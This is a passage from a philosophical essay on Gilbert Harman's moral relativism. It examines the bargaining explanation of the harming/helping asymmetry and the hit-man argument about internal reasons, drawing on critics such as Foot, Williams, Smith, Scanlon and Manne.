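The two societies help show why Harman appeals to an agreement and not just to shared attitudes. We can criticise the slave owners in the first society even if they feel no sympathy for their slaves, because they intend to live by principles whose consequences they have not noticed. A set of intentions, like a plan, can be inconsistent or self-defeating. This lets Harman explain how a whole society can be mistaken about what its morality requires, and how its members can argue about it. They have agreed in their intentions, not in their moral judgments, so they may still disagree about what their intentions commit them to.

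But none of this requires an agreement *between* people, since a hermit's intentions can be incoherent too. It is also hard to see how slave owners who died centuries ago could be parties to our agreement. Each party has to count on the others to intend the same, and nobody today keeps a promise on the understanding that those slave owners will keep theirs. We may share principles with them, but that is not enough for an agreement in Harman's sense.

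Critics have also asked whether agreements made under duress are binding, which seems a pressing question when slaves are parties. If they are not, there seems to be a moral principle prior to any agreement. Harman replies that this principle concerns agreement as a ritual, such as signing or promising, and is itself part of what we have agreed to in our intentions. He adds that our morality may condemn forcing people in a weak position to accept terms they would otherwise refuse, and that some people in our society may have been forced in this way. If so, our morality is incoherent and we have grounds within it to change it. This is a good answer for a society like ours, but it would not help slaves whose masters had no principle against such force.

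### Bargaining between the strong and the weak

Harman's main argument that morality rests on an agreement starts from a puzzle about harming and helping, and doesn't involve slavery or Hitler. Most people think a surgeon should help as many patients as possible, but must not cut up one patient to save five others with that patient's organs. They treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. This is hard to explain if morality comes from sympathy, which would seem to favour the five.

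Suppose instead that morality comes from tacit bargaining among people with different amounts of wealth and power. Each person forms intentions that are conditional on what others will do, and adjusts them until everyone can live with the result. Everyone would gain if people tried not to harm each other, but the rich and strong would not gain from a strong duty of mutual aid, because they would do most of the helping and get little in return. So Harman expects a compromise on mutual aid, in which "only a weaker principle of the latter sort would gain general acceptance" (quoted by Lomasky). He says he is explaining this feature of our morality, not endorsing it.

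Harman follows Hobbes in thinking that an agreement also explains why people believe they have an inalienable right to defend themselves. A person cannot normally intend now to let others kill him later, because he knows he would try to save himself when the time came. So he cannot sincerely join an agreement that requires him to let them. This argument depends on what people can intend, not on who is rich or strong, so it could be sound even if the bargaining explanation is not.

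Christopher New attacked the bargaining story in *Implicit Bargaining and Moral Beliefs* (1977), with a counterexample that Lomasky reports. Person A is strong but poor, and person B is weak but rich. B would gladly agree that neither should harm the other, but A would refuse because he has little to fear from B and could take B's wealth by force. So a ban on harm, like a duty of mutual aid, does not benefit everyone.

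Harman might answer that a strong man is rarely safe from several weaker men who join forces, and that a rich man can hire guards. He might also treat the two principles as a single bargain, in which A gives up robbery and B gives some help to the poor. This would answer another of Lomasky's objections, that self-interested rich people would reject even a weak duty of charity. But the strength of that duty would then depend on how dangerous the poor are, and if they were dangerous enough, it might be as strong as the duty not to harm. Harman would then have explained why there is some duty to help, but not why it is weaker.

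The surgeon is an awkward example for Harman. Rich people's organs fail too, and someone who does not yet know who will fall ill is more likely to end up among the five patients than to be the one the surgeon kills. A purely self-interested bargainer might therefore vote to let the surgeon operate, unless he feared being killed for his organs more than he feared organ failure.

Lomasky offers a rival explanation based on individual rights, in the tradition of John Locke. Each person has his own life to live, and rights protect him from interference. The surgeon's sixth patient has such a right, and a small gain in total welfare can never justify violating it. A strong duty to help, by contrast, would let other people's needs interrupt your plans at any moment. Lomasky takes it to mean that you must help someone whenever he would gain about as much as you would lose, or more.

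Lomasky acknowledges that a ban on harm also restricts people's plans. But he argues that there are a limited number of ways to violate someone's rights and you can avoid them by thinking ahead, whereas you can't make sure that nobody will ever need your help, because that depends on what other people want and do. He also thinks that under a strong duty of aid your goals would hardly be yours any more, since you would have no more reason to pursue them than anyone else who could do so equally well.

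The point about thinking ahead is less decisive than Lomasky believes, since careful people also harm others by accident. His explanation fits the surgeon case better than Harman's, because it rules out the operation whatever the odds of needing an organ. But Lomasky is mainly justifying the distinction between harming and helping, while Harman is trying to explain why people draw it. A good justification explains a belief only if people hold the belief because they have some grasp of the justification. Perhaps they do here, since "it's his body" is a natural thing to say about the sixth patient. Lomasky also considers Robert Coburn's proposal that natural selection favoured people who avoid harming others and help them only a little. He notes that Coburn gives no direct evidence for it, and that Harman could accept it by saying that our genes dispose us to bargain.

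## Professional criminals, a cruel husband and internalism about reasons

Harman's verdict on the hit man follows from three premises:

1. If the hit man morally ought not to kill Ortcutt, he has a reason not to kill him (moral rationalism).
2. He has a reason not to kill Ortcutt only if that reason connects with his existing motivations, directly or through sound deliberation (internalism about reasons).
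3. Nothing in his motivations tells against the killing, even after sound deliberation.

If all three premises are true, it is false that the hit man morally ought not to kill Ortcutt. The argument needs a small repair, because the hit man's desire to stay out of prison does count against the killing, so "reason" must mean something other than fear for himself. Anyone who still thinks he ought not to kill Ortcutt must then reject at least one premise.

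In 1975 Harman described the man in a way that made the third premise true. He assumed the second without argument, citing Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) only as an example of the Kantian view he rejected. In 1978 he offered more of an argument.

### What it is rational to accept

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman argues that two people can be subject to different moral demands without a more basic demand that explains the difference. English and French drivers keep to different sides of the road, but they are not an example, because both are subject to the more basic demand to follow the local rule.

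Harman first assumes that a moral demand applies to someone only if he accepts it, meaning that he intends to act on it, or fails to accept it only because of a nonmoral fault. The faults Harman lists are ignorance of the facts, failure to think something through, and mental defects such as irrationality, stupidity, confusion and mental illness. If moral faults also counted, an opponent could say that indifference to murder is a defect, and the demand not to kill would apply to everyone.

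The second assumption is that some people, without any such fault, reject a demand that applies to others. Harman is "inclined to suppose" that some professional criminals have no qualms about killing for gain, though they are not misinformed, confused or ill. He also cites the philosopher Richard Brandt's account of the Hopi, who seemed not to accept as strong a demand against cruelty to animals as middle-class Americans did. This evidence is thin, because Harman describes no actual criminal and reports that the psychological theories of the day supported different conclusions. He claims only that neither philosophy nor psychology has produced a strong case against him.

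The four-place formula of 1975 requires the agent to have certain attitudes. The 1978 argument depends instead on whether it would be rational for him to accept the demand, and this difference matters for some hit men.

| Hit man | Has the attitudes the 1975 formula requires | Could be subject to the demand not to kill, on the 1978 assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts that he should not kill outsiders, but does it for the money | Yes | Yes |
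| Would accept it if he knew how much his victims' families suffer | No | Yes |
| Would accept it if he were not mentally ill | No | Yes |
| Knows the facts, reasons well, is perfectly healthy and still doesn't accept it | No | No |

The last two rows conflict with the common view that mental illness excuses. In them, illness can leave a man subject to the demand not to kill, while good health releases him from it. Harman could add a condition that exempts the ill, since his assumption only states when a demand does *not* apply. But he would still have to decide whether a complete lack of conscience is an illness, and it would be strange if a killer's obligations depended on how psychiatrists classify him.

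Harman thinks that rational people change their existing attitudes no more than they need to, so two people who start with very different attitudes may still differ greatly after reasoning faultlessly. One objection is that some general principle must explain why a demand applies to one of them and not the other, and that this principle would be a moral demand on both. Harman answers that the principle is only that people should be rational, which is not a moral demand.

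Frankena held that anyone who judges an act right must judge any relevantly similar act right too. Harman accepts, as an odd consequence of his view, that he cannot agree, because killing Ortcutt might be wrong for Harman and not for the hit man. He keeps only the half of the principle on which, if it is wrong for someone else to do something, it would be wrong for Harman in a similar situation.

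The 1978 argument does not depend on how a sentence sounds, so Lomasky's suggestion that telling the hit man what he ought to do is merely pointless does not rebut it. To do that, a critic has to say which premise is false.

### "Ought" without a reason

Philippa Foot had rejected the first premise before Harman wrote. Her *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (Foot 1972) challenges Kant's distinction between imperatives that depend on what a person wants and categorical ones that do not. A man who wants hot coffee should warm the jug, but if he stops wanting it hot, the "should" no longer applies. A moral "should" applies whatever a person wants, but Foot points out that a "should" from etiquette or the rules of a club does too. A guest who cares nothing for table manners still should not eat peas off his knife, yet few philosophers would conclude that he has a reason to put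 the knife down. Foot denies the common view that moral considerations are different because they give everyone a reason to act. According to Hauptli's (2013) lecture notes on the paper, she thinks moral imperatives seem to have superior force because of the way people teach them.

On this view the hit man ought not to kill Ortcutt, but he has a reason not to only if the killing would damage something he cares about. He could agree that murder is immoral and go ahead with the killing without contradicting himself. This fits what many people would say about him, though it makes "ought" a criticism he has no reason to heed. Foot later rejected the comparison with etiquette (Women in Parenthesis' article for teachers on her paper, 2021).

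The comparison is still a problem for Harman. In 1975 he set aside the differences between moral agreements and the conventions of etiquette because he thought they did not matter to his thesis about logical form. He might treat the remark about the peas as a report from inside a code, like "As a Christian, you ought to turn the other cheek." But the remark sounds natural when a host who cares about manners makes it to a guest who does not, and Harman expects it to sound odd in that case.

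William Frankena argued instead that "reason" has two meanings. A justifying reason is a reason to think that a person ought to do something, and a motivating reason is a reason that could move the person to do it. If the hit man has a justifying reason to spare Ortcutt and lacks only a motivating one, then "reason" means different things in the first two premises, and no conclusion follows from combining them.

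Harman replies that nobody has produced evidence for this ambiguity, since Frankena's examples show only that some reasons are moral and others self-interested. He also finds the definition circular. To think that one ought to do something is to think that one has reasons to do it. If those are justifying reasons, this means thinking that one has a reason to think that one ought to do it, which leaves "ought" unexplained. Harman suspects that people miss this because they confuse "ought" with "obligation", though someone can have a legal obligation with no reason to obey it.

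The charge of circularity damages Frankena's definition more than his distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and a motivating reason as an answer to the question of why someone did it. Neither definition mentions "ought". Ordinary speech also supports the distinction, since we can say that the family's order was the hit man's reason for shooting Ortcutt without granting that it counted in favour of shooting him. But the distinction does not refute internalism, because internalists make their claim about normative reasons, holding that nothing counts in favour of the hit man's sparing Ortcutt unless it connects with something he cares about.

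### Would a fully rational hit man stop?

Internalism leaves the hit man without a reason not to kill only if sound deliberation would leave him unmoved. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a handout on Harman's 1978 paper, raises the question of whether the standards of rationality are all procedural, a matter of consistency and coherence. If they are, a consistent killer can meet them. Christine Korsgaard, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, requires somewhat more. She holds that a rational agent consistently follows general principles that express his conception of who he is. But loyalty to the family looks like such a principle, so she needs a further argument to show that the hit man has a reason not to kill.

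Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would all converge on the same basic desires, whatever they had wanted to begin with. This had to hold for every possible agent, since agreement among actual people might be an accident. The hit man would then have a reason to spare Ortcutt because a fully rational version of himself would want him to.

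Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, concedes that this argument failed. He had expected people to converge as they adjusted their principles and their judgments about cases to fit each other. But this method works only if the starting beliefs are good. Smith imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each examine the other's premises and reject them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. We would already have to know what is worth desiring to say which of them started from credible premises. In 1994 Smith had blamed such failures on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits that he could not define either without assuming the answer. The hit man starts much further away than these two, so he is even less likely to converge.

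Smith now argues from what it is to be an agent. We can rank agents by a standard internal to the kind, just as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. The best agents reliably do what they have most reason to do, even in circumstances very different from their own. They may be less reliable if their later desires conflict with their earlier ones or if other people get in their way. Smith concludes that ideal agents want everyone to have the abilities they need to get what they want, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. An agent who lacks these desires is open to criticism, so everyone has reasons to help and not to interfere, whatever they happen to want.

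Killing Ortcutt would interfere with him about as completely as possible, so on this view the hit man has a reason to spare him, however the hit man was raised. The hit man also has a reason to do what he wants, and Smith admits that his argument leaves the weights of these reasons vague, but a contract killing should be one of the easier cases to weigh.

The comparison with parasites points to a weakness, because a parasite can be excellent of its kind without doing its host any good. The hit man's success as an agent depends on whether other people interfere with him, but not obviously on his own wish to leave them alone. Smith responds by proposing that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, but the hit man might welcome that arrangement for everyone except himself. Smith postpones arguing that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

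Smith also objects to Harman's 1975 paper because it implies that only people who share our cooperative intentions have obligations, and so wrongly exempts powerful, selfish people who have no need to cooperate. Harman would accept that we cannot make inner judgments about such people. But he does not deny that people outside our agreement can have obligations under another agreement, such as the hit man's obligations to the family.

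Richard Joyce accepts much of Smith's theory of reasons but denies that people would converge, because what they would end up wanting depends on the desires they started with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that moral claims are systematically false. On Joyce's view, it is not true of anyone, including the hit man, that they morally ought not to kill. Harman avoids this result by making inner judgments relative, so many of them can still be true.

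### The husband who does not care

Nagel rejected the second premise by comparing concern for others with concern for one's own future. If a man will be in pain tomorrow, he has a reason to prevent it today, whatever he wants now, because tomorrow is as real as today. Nagel argued that other people are equally real, so their pain gives the man reasons too. The hit man would therefore have a reason to spare Ortcutt, regardless of his contempt.

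The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected both halves of the comparison. On his view, justice gives a person a reason only if he happens to want to be just, and the distant future matters as much as the near future only to someone with a particular kind of prudential psychology (Harrison and Craig 1998, *Internal and external reasons*). On the standard reading, Williams argues from the premises that a reason must be something a person could act on, so that it could explain what he did, and that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. This argument has no force against externalists who reject the first premise (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

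Some internalists reject it as well. In a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), Julia Markovits argues that people have some reasons that they would not have if they were fully rational. A muddled man, for instance, may have a reason to take advice that a clear-headed version of himself would not need. Markovits still accepts internalism on other grounds, and was then writing a book to show that it allows for moral reasons that everyone shares. If she is right, the third premise is false.

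Williams's best-known example is a man who treats his wife badly. In a passage that Manne quotes, Williams tells the man that he has a reason to be nicer to her, "because she is your wife", and the man answers that he really does not care. Williams can find no motive in him to appeal to. Williams is happy to call the man "ungrateful, inconsiderate, hard, sexist, nasty, selfish, brutal", and to say that it would be better if he were nicer, and refuses only to say that the man has a reason to be.

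This is very like Harman's treatment of the hit man, except that Williams declines to say that the person "has a reason", whereas Harman declines to say that he "ought". Elsewhere Williams says that someone who breaks an obligation may have had no reason to keep it, and may have behaved badly without being irrational. That sounds closer to Foot than to Harman. Derek Parfit, however, reads Williams as holding that "ought" implies a reason, and so as treating some people's moral obligations as illusory.

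T. M. Scanlon objected in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that Williams's list of criticisms undermines Williams's own position. To call the husband inconsiderate or brutal is partly to say that he fails to see his wife's suffering as a reason to treat her better. This is hard to understand as a failing if her suffering is not a reason for him. If Scanlon is right, Ortcutt's life gives the hit man a reason not to shoot, but the hit man's contempt for outsiders keeps him from seeing it. Parfit adds that the criticisms lose much of their force if cruel people have no reason to care that they are cruel.

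### "If he were not defective, he would have a reason"

Manne defends Williams by denying that every defect is a failure to respond to reasons one has. In her evaluative sense of "ought", "John ought to help" means that John is defective in some way if he does not. Only the "ought" she calls prescriptive calls on him to act, and in her view reasons support prescriptions. The husband has no moral reason to treat his wife better, but he would have one if he were not defective, and his lack of that reason is part of what is wrong with him. Manne quotes Harman's remarks about Hitler in support because they condemn Hitler without telling him what to do.

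Manne models this on a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. A man ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he does not go. One can infer from this both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. Manne concludes that he ought not to, although a decent man in his place would have a decisive reason to tell them. In the same way, the husband ought to care about his wife's suffering, and if he cared, he ought to stop hurting her. It does not follow that, as he is now, he has a reason to stop.

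Manne acknowledges that the parallel is incomplete, because the neighbour's decision is already settled while the husband might start to care tomorrow. To address this difference, she argues that advice presupposes that the person can follow it. To follow *moral* advice, he must act out of the concern behind it, since otherwise he is only obeying, as a trained horse does. Some people cannot do this because they do not care, even deep down, about the person at risk. Manne says they are almost literally deaf to moral advice, and that telling such a husband to respect his wife is a bit like telling a stone not to fall on her.

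Manne admits that the link between reasons and advice is a stipulation, and that her claims about incapacity are the least secure part of the argument. The hit man shows why those claims are insecure, since she would have to treat him much like Lomasky's station wagon, although he understands our protests and is capable of loyalty. Lomasky would say that the hit man can follow our advice but won't. Manne can answer that the incapacity may be selective, so that a man responds to only some people as fellow human beings. This fits fairly well with someone whose family taught him contempt for outsiders. She also allows us to blame a man for having become unresponsive in this way, though the hit man's childhood makes him harder to blame.

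Manne believes her account avoids what she calls vulgar moral relativism, which would stop us from condemning the husband. Her evaluative judgments do not depend on his motives or on any agreement with him. On her account, he ought to care, his wife ought not to suffer this treatment, and other people may well be obliged to help her escape. His indifference rules out only the advice, and it makes him a worse man. For similar reasons, Manne calls "Moral Relativism Defended" a "somewhat misleadingly entitled" paper.

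Whether she avoids relativism altogether depends on how relativism is defined. On her account, the cruel husband is not subject to a prescription that applies to more decent husbands, which comes close to what Harman in 1978 called normative moral relativism. She differs from Harman mainly in taking it as beyond question that we can condemn the husband without any relativity, which Harman left open.

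Relativists do not have to accept internalism either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral relativism, revised in June 2026, most arguments for relativism do not depend on internalism, and some relativists, including David Wong in a 2006 book, criticise it. Such a relativist could say that, by our moral standards, the hit man has a reason to spare Ortcutt whether or not he cares.
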